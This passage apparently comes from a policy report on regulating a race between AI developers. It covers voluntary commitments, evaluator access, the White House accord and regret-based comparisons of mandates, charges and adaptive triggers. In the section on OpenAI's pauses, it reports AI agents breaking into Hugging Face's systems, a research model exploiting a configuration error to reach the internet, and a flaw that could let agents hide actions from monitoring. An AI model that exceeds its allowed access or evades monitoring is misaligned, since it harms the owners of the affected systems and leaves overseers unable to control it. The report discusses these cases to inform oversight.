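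It is unclear whether rivals had followed Anthropic. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so the general form of the policy had spread, but a framework can leave the company free to decide when to stop. It is also unclear whether dropping the pledge improved Anthropic's competitive position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic in September as the company winning the AI race, but a company with strong products could have reached that position with the pledge still in place.

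OpenAI has also been accused of breaking its pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Its former safety researcher Jan Leike made the claim, and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders could hardly settle such a dispute without access to the company's records.

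#### OpenAI's pauses

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

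A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from the research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI did stop training and used the time for repairs, but it decided by itself when they were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected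 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The two pauses add up to 25 days. A safe developer in the race model loses much more time, because at a speed advantage of 1.5 it needs a year for work that an unsafe rival finishes in eight months. OpenAI's other precautions also slowed it down, so 25 days understates its total delay. Still, a company can pause this long and keep its lead if its nearest rival is more than a month behind, and such a pause is little evidence of whether the company would accept a slower pace for years.

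PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Meta may have ignored the pause, taken advantage of it or carried out plans it had made earlier. Even if a rival had paused in the same months, it would not necessarily have been copying OpenAI, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own and had reasons to tighten their security.

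#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities to give risk prevention time to catch up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed three steps. The first, which Anthropic would take on its own, was to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The other two were common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take the first step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

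Anthropic had largely kept its promise by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Other evaluators had less access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

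OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reaches the same verdict, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI show the difference:

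| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything that raises technical, security or intellectual property problems |
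| Publication | No veto on findings, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This alerts readers to some omissions, but not to any problems that Apollo never had the chance to discover.

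This is the clearest sign of imitation among these cases. A leading company made a commitment, and its closest rival adopted a weaker version about two months later. But OpenAI was under other pressure too. In the week of the announcement, California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also linked the assessments to an agreement it had made with the White House.

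#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

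In early December nobody could yet judge whether the companies had kept most of these promises. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have their board committees meet by then.

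All six companies signed the accord together, so it is not evidence of whether any of them would have followed another. Signing together did remove one reason to hesitate, since none had to sign alone. But the accord does not commit them to a slower pace. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four stronger arrangements, in which developers stop certain work when a model is found to have dangerous abilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, by mutual agreement, or because the law requires it. They could also share a single auditor and all pause if any one developer's model failed its tests. Under the accord, the other companies have no duty to pause if one company fails an audit.

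### Why rivals might follow

Amodei's explanation for imitation differs from the model's. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice influenced them.

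If Amodei is right, the companies that matter most are those that compete for the same researchers, so a regulator should look at hiring records as well as sales. A practice could then spread even if the company that introduced it earned less. But it would spread only as far as recruits and customers can see it. Outsiders can see a promise to admit evaluators, but they mostly can't see careful work inside a training run. Amodei has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for its mission, while thezvi replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but not always.

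The events of 2026 are too few to measure how strongly companies copy one another. Suppose a laboratory has a one in two chance of adopting any new precaution within three months for its own reasons. If a company introduced three precautions, its rival would have a one in eight chance of adopting all of them in that time without imitating it. The actual cases also share causes, including the Hugging Face attack, the threat of lawsuits and pressure from the White House. Companies may announce a pause only when they would lose little by it, and such a pause cannot show what would happen if a leader gave up its chance to win the race.

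A regulator could collect better evidence by asking companies, in confidence, when and why they began considering each precaution. Internal documents showing that a rival's decision changed a company's plans would be more informative than the order of the announcements. Without such evidence, it is safer to value a commitment for what it changes at the company that makes it, and not to count on it influencing others.

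### Suppliers as hubs

Chip makers and cloud companies also have ties to many developers, and they can influence them without relying on imitation. A supplier can make safety a condition of sale, so the customer has to comply or find its computing power elsewhere. This could work even in the nearly complete network of leading developers, where one developer's example has little effect on the others.

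Suppose a developer's speed is proportional to its computing power. If it is s times as fast as a safe developer, a supplier would have to withhold a share of 1 − 1/s of that power to bring it back to the safe developer's speed. For a speed advantage of 1.5, that share is one third. Withholding it takes away the developer's lead, as would a penalty that slowed the developer for breaking a promise.

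A single supplier may not control enough of a developer's computing power for a regulator to rely on it alone. Anthropic's disclosed commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX, together with its contract with Akamai, come to about $563 billion. The largest part, the leases with Broadcom, makes up 29%, so no supplier reaches one third, though any two of the four largest together do. These sums cover different periods and some are upper limits, so they only roughly indicate each supplier's share of the computing power. They suggest that a regulator would need several suppliers to act together, particularly because a supplier that refused a customer could lose the business to another.

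Nvidia, the chip supplier among the accord's signatories, started the Open Secure AI Alliance after the Hugging Face attack. More than 100 organisations joined, including Microsoft, SpaceX and Intel. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the members plan to develop protective standards for AI agents. Such standards could reach many developers quickly. But neither the alliance's plans nor the accord obliges Nvidia to refuse chips to a careless customer, and Nvidia has little reason to want its customers to slow down because it sells them chips.

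If suppliers had discretion over safety, Google, Amazon or Microsoft could delay Anthropic on the pretext of safety, because they compete with it as well as supplying it. A regulator should therefore set the condition itself, apply it to all suppliers and let developers appeal. This would be closer to a mandate than to a voluntary commitment, although the government would have fewer companies to supervise. The government would still need someone to determine whether a developer's work was safe, since a supplier can see how much computing power a customer uses but not how carefully it tests its models.

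### Entrenchment and capture

Karpf objects that the AI industry should not police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company that is ahead and about to sell shares. He agrees that competition creates dangerous incentives, but considers this a reason for public regulation. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a similar suspicion from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

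Whether commitments entrench the leaders depends on who bears the burden. Smaller competitors gain time if Anthropic and OpenAI pay for evaluators and delay their own models, but may lose if the two companies receive subsidies in return or their practices become a legal requirement for everyone. In the simulations, funding or speeding up committed hubs achieved very little, so a regulator has no good reason, based on the model, to reward leaders in ways that increase their advantage.

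Exempting small companies from the resulting rules may not be enough to protect them. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in recent legislation spare them from compliance. A large company can, for example, use contracts to pass its obligations on to smaller business partners. Before turning a leader's commitment into a general rule, a regulator should ask small developers what the rule would cost them.

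Capture is harder to prevent. A regulator that depends on a few companies for its main achievement has a reason to overlook their lapses, because exposing a lapse would also show that its policy is weak. The companies also control much of the evidence. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism even if it takes no money.

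A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the evaluators itself, publishing the terms of their access and requiring each company to announce in advance if it plans to weaken its commitment. Anthropic's agreement already lets METR dispute redactions in public, and a regulator could ask every laboratory for the same term. It could also set penalties for breaching a signed commitment. These measures need legal powers, and a government with those powers could bind the companies directly.

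*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary actions. A regulator can accept a leading developer's offer of access without letting that developer decide how fast the industry should go or what rules its competitors should follow. The regulator would be wise to use that access to prepare a rule it can enforce if the offer is withdrawn, since companies may find their promises hardest to keep when winning seems close.

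## Comparing the options without probabilities

Mandates, incentives and commitments each work well in some races and badly in others. A regulator that knew how likely each kind of race was could choose the policy with the best average result. Even without those probabilities, the regulator can work out in which kinds of race each policy fails and how serious each failure would be.

### Robust Decision Making

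Robust Decision Making is a procedure for doing this with a computer model. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision begin with four lists: the uncertainties that the decision maker cannot control, the policies it could adopt, the relationships that turn a policy into results, and the measures of success. They then take these steps:

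1. Run the model for each policy in a large number of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties.
2. Mark the futures in which a policy falls short of an agreed standard.
3. Look for what those futures have in common.
4. Amend the policy to deal with the failures, or add a new one, and test again.

Maximising expected value means finding the policy that best suits a forecast. Robust Decision Making instead examines the policies to find the conditions under which they would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. A robust policy may do slightly worse than the best one in the future that most people expect, but do acceptably in the others. *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing from PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam,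 recommends the method for near-term decisions with long-term consequences.

Helgeson illustrates a closely related approach with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The reservoirs were required to have a 95% chance of meeting the whole demand for water in any given year. The researchers started by calculating which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that standard, rather than by forecasting the climate. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the "too dry" climates were, which is easier than predicting the local climate in detail. The drawback is that a slight shortage and a severe one both count as "too dry".

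RAND, an American research organisation, uses Robust Decision Making for water planning, energy and coastal protection. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) applies it to climate policy, where governments also have several objectives. The method is less useful when a decision maker has very few options, because there is little to amend.

For AI there are so far mainly proposals, such as simulating tens of thousands of scenarios for organisations that work on AI policy. No published study seems to have applied the whole procedure to a race between AI developers, but Cimpeanu and colleagues carried out part of it. They varied the disaster risk and the detection probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the speed advantage from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, for two lengths of race. These values give almost 15,000 possible futures for each type of network, but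 they ran only some of them. They kept the prize, the market income and the cost of precautions fixed, and did not use a policy's failures to redesign it.

### A regret table

A small version of the comparison can be done by hand. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. The table below shows regret as a share of the best outcome for the four futures in which Cimpeanu and colleagues tested committed hubs. Earnings are per developer per round, calculated from the payoff formulas of Han and colleagues with a speed advantage of 1.5. The detection probability is 0.5 in the early races and 0.6 in the late ones.

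| Race and disaster risk | All safe | All unsafe | Outcome without a rule | Regret of a mandate | Regret of no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 0.5 | 51 | 38 | Unsafe | 0 | 25% |
| Early, 0.1 | 51 | 69 | Unsafe | 26% | 0 |
| Late, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Late, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.16 | Safe | 13% | 13% |

The largest regret is 26% for a mandate that covers everyone and 25% for no rule, so the two options are nearly equal on this test. In the late races they do not differ at all. With this much detection, developers in a well-mixed population take precautions on their own, and only a policy that encouraged speed could reach the 1.16 in the last row.

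Measuring regret in earnings instead of percentages makes the two policies look further apart. The largest regret is then about 18 per round for the mandate and about 13 for no rule. But this measure gives almost no weight to late races, because each round brings in very little.

### Testing more futures

The near-tie depends on the choice of 0.5 and 0.1 as the risks. Without a rule, regret in an early race is highest when the risk is about 0.77, just too low to make developers careful. Two unsafe developers then earn 17.7 each, although they could earn 51 each by being safe, so the regret is 65%. A mandate's regret is highest when there is no risk. Unsafe developers would then earn 76.5 each, and the mandate reduces that by a third. Over the full range of risks, a mandate therefore has a much smaller maximum regret than no rule.

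This result holds for other speed advantages up to a point. Leaving out market income and the cost of precautions, a mandate's largest regret in an early race is 1 − 1/s. That is 33% at a speed advantage of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 80% at 5. Without a rule, two developers stay unsafe until (1 − p_r) × s has fallen to one third. At that point an unsafe pair earns a third of what a safe pair would, so the largest regret is 67% whatever the speed advantage. With N developers it is

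1 − 1/(N × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N,

or 82% for three developers and 91% for five. A mandate has the smaller maximum regret if the speed advantage is below 3 in a race between two developers, or below about 11 in a race between five.

Maximum regret doesn't measure how many futures go badly. To measure this, a regulator can set a tolerance for regret, as in the Boston study, and find the range of risks in which each policy exceeds it. The next table shows these ranges for a tolerance of 10% in an early race between two developers, calculated with the full formulas.

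| Speed advantage | A mandate fails at a risk | No rule fails at a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Below 0.11 | From 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 1.5 | Below 0.26 | From 0.40 to 0.77 |
| 2 | Below 0.44 | From 0.55 to 0.83 |
| 3 | Below 0.63 | From 0.70 to 0.88 |

If skipping precautions gives developers a speed advantage of 1.5, experts who put the risk at 0.3 and 0.9 could both accept a mandate, because they would only have to agree that the risk is above 0.26. The speed advantage matters as much as the risk. At a risk of 0.5, a mandate is acceptable when precautions take little time but not when skipping them makes developers three times as fast. A regulator would therefore gain a lot from measuring how much time precautions take, which it can do before any disaster.

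### Adding harm to outsiders

These figures include only what developers earn. Suppose each unsafe developer's disaster also costs the public a fixed sum, and safe developers cause no disasters. In the early race with a risk of 0.1, speed brings each developer an extra 17.85 per round, or 1,190 over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race. One in ten such developers has a disaster, so the expected harm to the public outweighs this gain if a disaster costs the public more than 11,900, which is 1.2 times the prize of 10,000 and 3.5 times what a safe developer earns over the same 67 rounds.

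The regrets in the two early races change long before the harm reaches that level:

| Harm to outsiders per disaster | Largest regret of a mandate | Largest regret of no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 3,400 | 20% | 75% |
| 6,800 | 13% | 125% |
| 11,900 | 0 | 200% |

A regret above 100% means the policy leaves society with a net loss when the best policy would have brought a gain. Even if the harm to outsiders from a disaster is only a third of the value of the prize, having no rule is the much riskier of the two options.

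In the late race with a risk of 0.1, if harm grows in proportion to developers' earnings, safety becomes best once the harm exceeds 1.5 times a safe developer's earnings. Harm of 3.5 times those earnings therefore makes safety best there too, and the mandate is then best or tied for best in every row. If the harm is a fixed sum, it would have to exceed about 1,025,000, or roughly 100 prizes, before safety was better than speed, because the small gain from speed adds up over hundreds of thousands of rounds. But this matters only to a regulator considering encouraging speed, because developers in that race are safe without any policy.

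With the hypothetical prize of $1 trillion used earlier, a harm of 1.2 prizes is $1.2 trillion, more than a thousand times the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in California's law. The figure of 1.2 prizes also depends on the lowest risk considered. At a risk of 1%, the harm would have to exceed about 16 prizes for a mandate to be the better policy. Outside harm is therefore unlikely to justify a mandate for work that is almost certainly harmless, and exempting such work from the mandate would avoid the problem.

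### Incentives, commitments and networks

The other policies can go into the same table, although the papers do not report average earnings for all of them. The charge below is the fine of 50 per round on unsafe work calculated for the early race, assuming the government can collect it and returns the money to developers. Entries in words are inferred from how common unsafe work was in the simulations.

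| Policy | Early, 0.5 | Early, 0.1 | Late, 0.3 | Late, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, any network | 0 | 26% | 0 | 13% |
| No rule, well-mixed | 25% | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| No rule, scale-free | Below 25% | Small | At most 10% | At most 13% |
| A tenth committed, well-mixed | 25% | Almost 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Hubs committed, scale-free | Well below 25% | Small | Usually 0 | Usually 13% |
| Charge of 50, well-mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
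| Voluntary agreements, well-mixed | Small | Small | Not tested | Not tested |

A mandate has the same regret on every network because it makes every developer act safely. The case for no rule is slightly stronger on scale-free networks. At a risk of 0.5, Cimpeanu and colleagues found a clear improvement on the clustered type. The extra risk-taking on these networks in late races is beneficial at a risk of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

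The upper limits in the scale-free row come from analyzing single races. In the first, third and fourth columns, a race between a safe and an unsafe developer yields at least as much on average as the worse of the two uniform pairs, so a mixture of developers cannot do worse than that pair. In a late race, the mixed pair does better than both uniform pairs. At a risk of 0.1, the safe developer earns 2.04 and the unsafe one 0.88, an average of 1.46. The safe developer gains customers when its rival is caught, and only one of the two pays for precautions. The table leaves out this advantage because it measures regret against uniform industries.

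Relying on committed developers is a good choice only if the ties between developers form the right kind of network. In a well-mixed population, committed developers achieve about as much as having no rule, so a regulator loses little by trying this approach, as long as it does not delay something more effective.

The charge has the smallest maximum regret of the policies with a complete set of figures. The table leaves out how hard it is to catch unsafe work and collect the fines. The agreements that Han and colleagues studied achieve something similar without a fine on all unsafe work, but the researchers examined them only in short races.

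In their study of rewards and sanctions, Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the risk is unknown. Their reasoning is much like that of a regulator that wants to limit regret. They suggest strong sanctions for technologies known early on to be dangerous, such as new aircraft models and medical products.

The last step of the procedure is to use these failures to amend the policy. A mandate does badly at low risks because precautions take time and money. Suppose that better testing tools let safe developers move at 1.2 steps per round instead of 1, while unsafe ones still move at 1.5, and cut the cost of precautions from 1 to 0.2. Even without counting the saving in cost, the mandate's regret in the early race with a risk of 0.1 falls from 26% to 11%, and in the late race it disappears. Public investment in faster and cheaper tests would therefore make a mandate more robust, although this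 calculation leaves out the cost of the research. The mandate would still be needed, because at a risk of 0.5 developers would still earn more by skipping precautions.

### Four ways to choose

If a disaster harms outsiders by more than 11,900, a mandate does at least as well as no rule in all four futures and better in the early ones. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it means the regulator does not need to choose between standards for comparing the options. If the harm is smaller, the choice depends on what the regulator wants to achieve.

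#### Avoiding the worst case

Helgeson mentions a rule that judges each action by its worst consequence and needs no probabilities. If a regulator counts only developers' earnings, a mandate and no regulation tie under this rule across the four futures. Both have a worst result of 1.00 per round, because developers earn little in late races. In the early races alone, a mandate ranks higher, with a minimum of 51 against 38.

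Critics of this standard point out that the most extreme future on the list determines the choice, however improbable that future is. Anyone can add a future in which leaving developers alone destroys civilisation, and an opponent can add one in which a mandate destroys it by letting a reckless foreign developer win. Defenders can reply that a good average is little comfort after a loss from which nobody recovers. That is a good reason to use the standard for irreversible disasters, if the regulator first agrees on which futures are plausible, but the standard is a poor guide to ordinary commercial losses.

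#### Minimising the largest regret

In the first table, having no rule is better than a mandate by one percentage point by this standard. With the full range of risks and a speed advantage of 1.5, a mandate is better by a wide margin. If a charge is feasible, it beats both in the four futures.

Adding an option that the regulator would reject can change how the other options rank by regret. Suppose that a joint testing centre would yield 55 per round in the early race with a risk of 0.5, but only 20 in the early race with a risk of 0.1. Its largest regret is 71%, so the regulator rejects it. Yet it raises the best possible result at a risk of 0.5 from 51 to 55, which increases the regret of no rule at that risk from 25% to 30%. The mandate's largest regret stays at 26%, so the mandate now ranks above no rule.

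Adding or removing an option can change how the others rank by regret. A government has to answer for opportunities it missed, so learning of a better one can fairly change how people judge its decision, even if this seems irrational. It therefore makes sense to list the realistic options before calculating regret, and to check whether the ranking of the others changes when one is removed.

#### Maximising expected value

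A regulator could still use rough probabilities. The late races do not affect the choice between a mandate and no rule, because developers behave the same way under both. In an early race, where the risk is either 0.1 or 0.5, a mandate has higher expected earnings than no rule if the probability that the risk is 0.5 exceeds 58%. If a disaster also costs outsiders 3,400, this threshold falls to 25%.

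Nobody knows this probability, and a precise-looking guess can hide disagreement about it. But a regulator that declines to guess still has to act. If it imposes a mandate to raise expected earnings, it acts as if the probability were above 58%, and it might as well state that assumption so others can challenge it. It could also use a range instead of a single number. Helgeson notes that some decision theorists represent beliefs by a set of probabilities. If experts' estimates run from 30% to 80%, expected earnings give no clear answer when there is no outside harm, but they favour a mandate across the whole range when the harm is 3,400.

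#### Building resilience

Resilience means being able to notice harm early, limit it and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend it as the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI. A government might strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, regardless of who is ahead in the race or how long it lasts.

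In the race model, resilience reduces the harm to outsiders from each disaster. Halving that harm from 6,800 to 3,400 lowers the largest regret of having no rule from 125% to 75%. Resilience therefore makes a wrong decision about a mandate less harmful, but it does not settle whether to have one.

Resilience helps little if society cannot recover from the first serious disaster. It also does not change the race, because developers in the model gain nothing from a better-protected public. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, which would give institutions time to learn from smaller failures. Their approach is therefore most convincing for a late race. But defences that are useful in a late race usually have some value in an early one too, so a government can build them before it knows which kind of race it is in, as long as it does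 not treat them as a reason to do nothing about the developers.

### How the comparison can mislead

The first table showed a near-tie because it covered too narrow a range of futures. The measure of success can distort the results just as much. If a regulator counts earnings over a whole early race instead of per round, the mandate has no regret at a risk of either 0.5 or 0.1, while having no rule has a regret of 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.1. Late races cannot be compared this way. The model stops counting market income when a race ends, so the unsafe race would look worse merely because it ends sooner.

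The charge depends just as much on what counts as a loss. If the government keeps the fines and the regulator counts only developers' earnings, the regret at a risk of 0.1 rises from zero to 73%. A regulator should therefore repeat the comparison with every measure of loss an affected group could reasonably defend, and publish the results that change.

It is also easy to mistake robustness within a model for robustness in the world. Running thousands of futures tests a policy against different numbers, but all of the runs share the model's assumptions. Changing one of these can matter more than any of the numbers:

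| Change to the early-race model | Regret of a mandate at a risk of 0.1 | Regret of no rule at a risk of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 25% |
| Either developer's disaster ruins both | 18% | 62% |
| The mandate reaches only one of the two developers | 0 | 25% |

The last row makes the mandate look better than it is, because a rule that reaches only one developer hardly changes the outcome. In that case, the mandate's regret at a risk of 0.5, where it was supposed to help, rises from zero to 24%.

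A misprint in the payoff table of the paper by Cimpeanu and colleagues leaves out the square on the detection probability for two unsafe developers, although the text has the correct formula. With the misprinted formula, an unsafe pair in the late race with a risk of 0.1 would earn 0.73 per round instead of 1.16, and safety would seem to be the better choice.

A regulator should therefore repeat the exercise with models that make other assumptions. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for example, firms can slow down a little instead of choosing between two speeds. The regulator should also ask opponents of the policy to suggest futures, since its own analysts may not think of the ones in which the policy fails.

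## Tying rules to triggers and revising them

A regulator has to start with one rule, although it will know more about the race in a year. It can decide in advance how the rule will change as evidence comes in. This adaptive policy begins with a step that would be acceptable in most futures. The regulator then lists the signs that would show the step is too weak or no longer necessary. For each sign, it sets a trigger, an observable event or measurement that starts, tightens or ends a rule. It prepares the response to each trigger beforehand and schedules reviews of the whole plan in case it has chosen the wrong signs.

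Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that Dutch researchers developed for water management, arranges such steps on a map. Planners ask under what conditions each policy would stop working. A dyke of a given height, for example, fails above a certain sea level. Nobody knows when the sea will reach that level, but planners can tie the next step to the level rather than to a date. They also draw the routes from each policy to its possible replacements, so that a cheap first step does not close off a route they may need later.

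### A pathway from an uncertain start

Suppose a regulator does not know whether the race is early or late. It could begin by requiring the leading developers to run agreed tests, report the results in confidence and admit outside evaluators, while the government pays for research into faster and cheaper tests. This step could fail in two ways. In a short race, ordinary fines are too small to slow anyone down. In a long race with little danger, developers would keep paying for precautions that achieve nothing. The regulator therefore prepares for both, here with illustrative triggers:

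| Trigger | Prepared response | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators cannot rule out that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading developer | Developers repeat any work done without precautions and reserve part of their computing power for customers and safety | Two reviews in a row rule out a doubling |
| A leading developer skips promised tests, or its model causes a serious incident | The developer stops training that model | An evaluator confirms the repairs |
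| Two yearly reviews find little danger, and precautions cost over a tenth of developers' income | Audits continue, but the costliest tests become voluntary | A serious incident, or signs of a shorter race |
| A foreign rival comes within six months of the leader | The regulator shortens any pauses and offers the rival's government matching limits | The gap widens, or an agreement takes effect |
| Three years pass | The legislature votes on whether to keep the rule | A new rule replaces it, or it lapses |

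METR's October assessment of Anthropic would have set off the first trigger, but not one that required proof of a doubling. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, then at the upper end of METR's range AI alone had raised the pace to 2.4 times the earlier one.

The regulator would then move to the early-race response. If two later reviews found a speed-up between 1.1 and 1.6, developers would return to the original mandate but would have lost some capability research in the meantime. If a review found a threefold speed-up, the regulator might need to cap the risk each company may create. Only evaluators who already know the companies could enforce such a cap at short notice, so the first step includes admitting them even though the race may turn out to be long.

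The threshold for triggering enforcement should depend on how much harm would result from enforcing rules unnecessarily and from failing to enforce them when needed. In the hypothetical example of a decision under risk, enforcement was worthwhile once the probability of a short race passed 20%, so waiting until a short race was nearly certain would be a mistake.

### The value of waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that adopting a technology slowly at first can be best when its harms are irreversible and society learns from experience how dangerous it is.

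An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being harmless and worth 60, and a 30% chance of doing irreversible damage of 100. Adopting it now is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 50. If society learns during that year whether the technology is harmful, it can adopt it only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average. But if society could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 10, adopting it now would be worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 10 = 39, which is more than waiting is worth.

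Waiting also doesn't help if people learn only by using the technology. A year without use would then reduce the average from 12 to 5. A trial at a tenth of full scale would be worth about 33, because it would reveal the danger while limiting the damage to 10.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies developers that learn privately both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. It finds that an adaptive cap on how fast the technology may expand gives the best worst-case guarantee. A regulator must also be willing to stick to its plan later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) finds that an evolving limit on quantity is the only robust rule that works without the regulator binding itself in advance, which helps when the next government may not honour this one's promises.

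The case for waiting weakens when rivals do not wait. Suppose a foreign developer may go ahead, and a disaster there would do the same damage of 100 at home. If the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting is worth 5 instead of 35, because it gives up benefits without preventing the damage. Waiting is better than adopting now only if the probability that the rival goes ahead is below about 77%. If the rival would also take 20 of the benefits, the limit falls to 52%.

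A government may also lose the power to act while it waits. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events and changes in AI development that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. A regulator that chooses to wait should therefore use the time to obtain the staff, legal powers and access to companies it would need to act later.

### How far behind a rule can fall

If the measured length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, as METR's time horizon recently has, it grows 2⁶ = 64-fold in two years. If systems could do one day's human work when legislators drafted a rule, a rule that took effect two years later would apply to systems that could do 64 days' work. The table gives the growth for other delays and doubling times.

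| Delay before the rule starts | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 64 times | 8 times |

These figures illustrate the problem and are not a forecast. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last for two years, and shortening the doubling time from four months to three quadruples the result. The measurements are also weighted towards tasks that are easy to check, and a system with a horizon 64 times longer is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. Some rules stay useful longer than others. A fixed list of tests may soon be useless, but a duty to let evaluators choose new tests for each model can remain useful through several doublings.

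The same arithmetic helps a regulator decide how early to set a trigger. Suppose a rule must be in force before horizons reach 160 hours, about a working month. If the response takes a year to prepare and horizons grow eightfold in that time, the trigger should be at 20 hours. The human task times could be off by a factor of 2.3, and allowing for that lowers the trigger to about 9 hours. If the regulator has already prepared the response and needs only two months to start it, the trigger can be at 113 hours, or 49 with the same allowance for error. Preparing in advance therefore lets a regulator wait for better evidence before it imposes any burden.

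### GPT-6 Astra and company thresholds

AI companies already use their own triggers. OpenAI rates the risks of its models under its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

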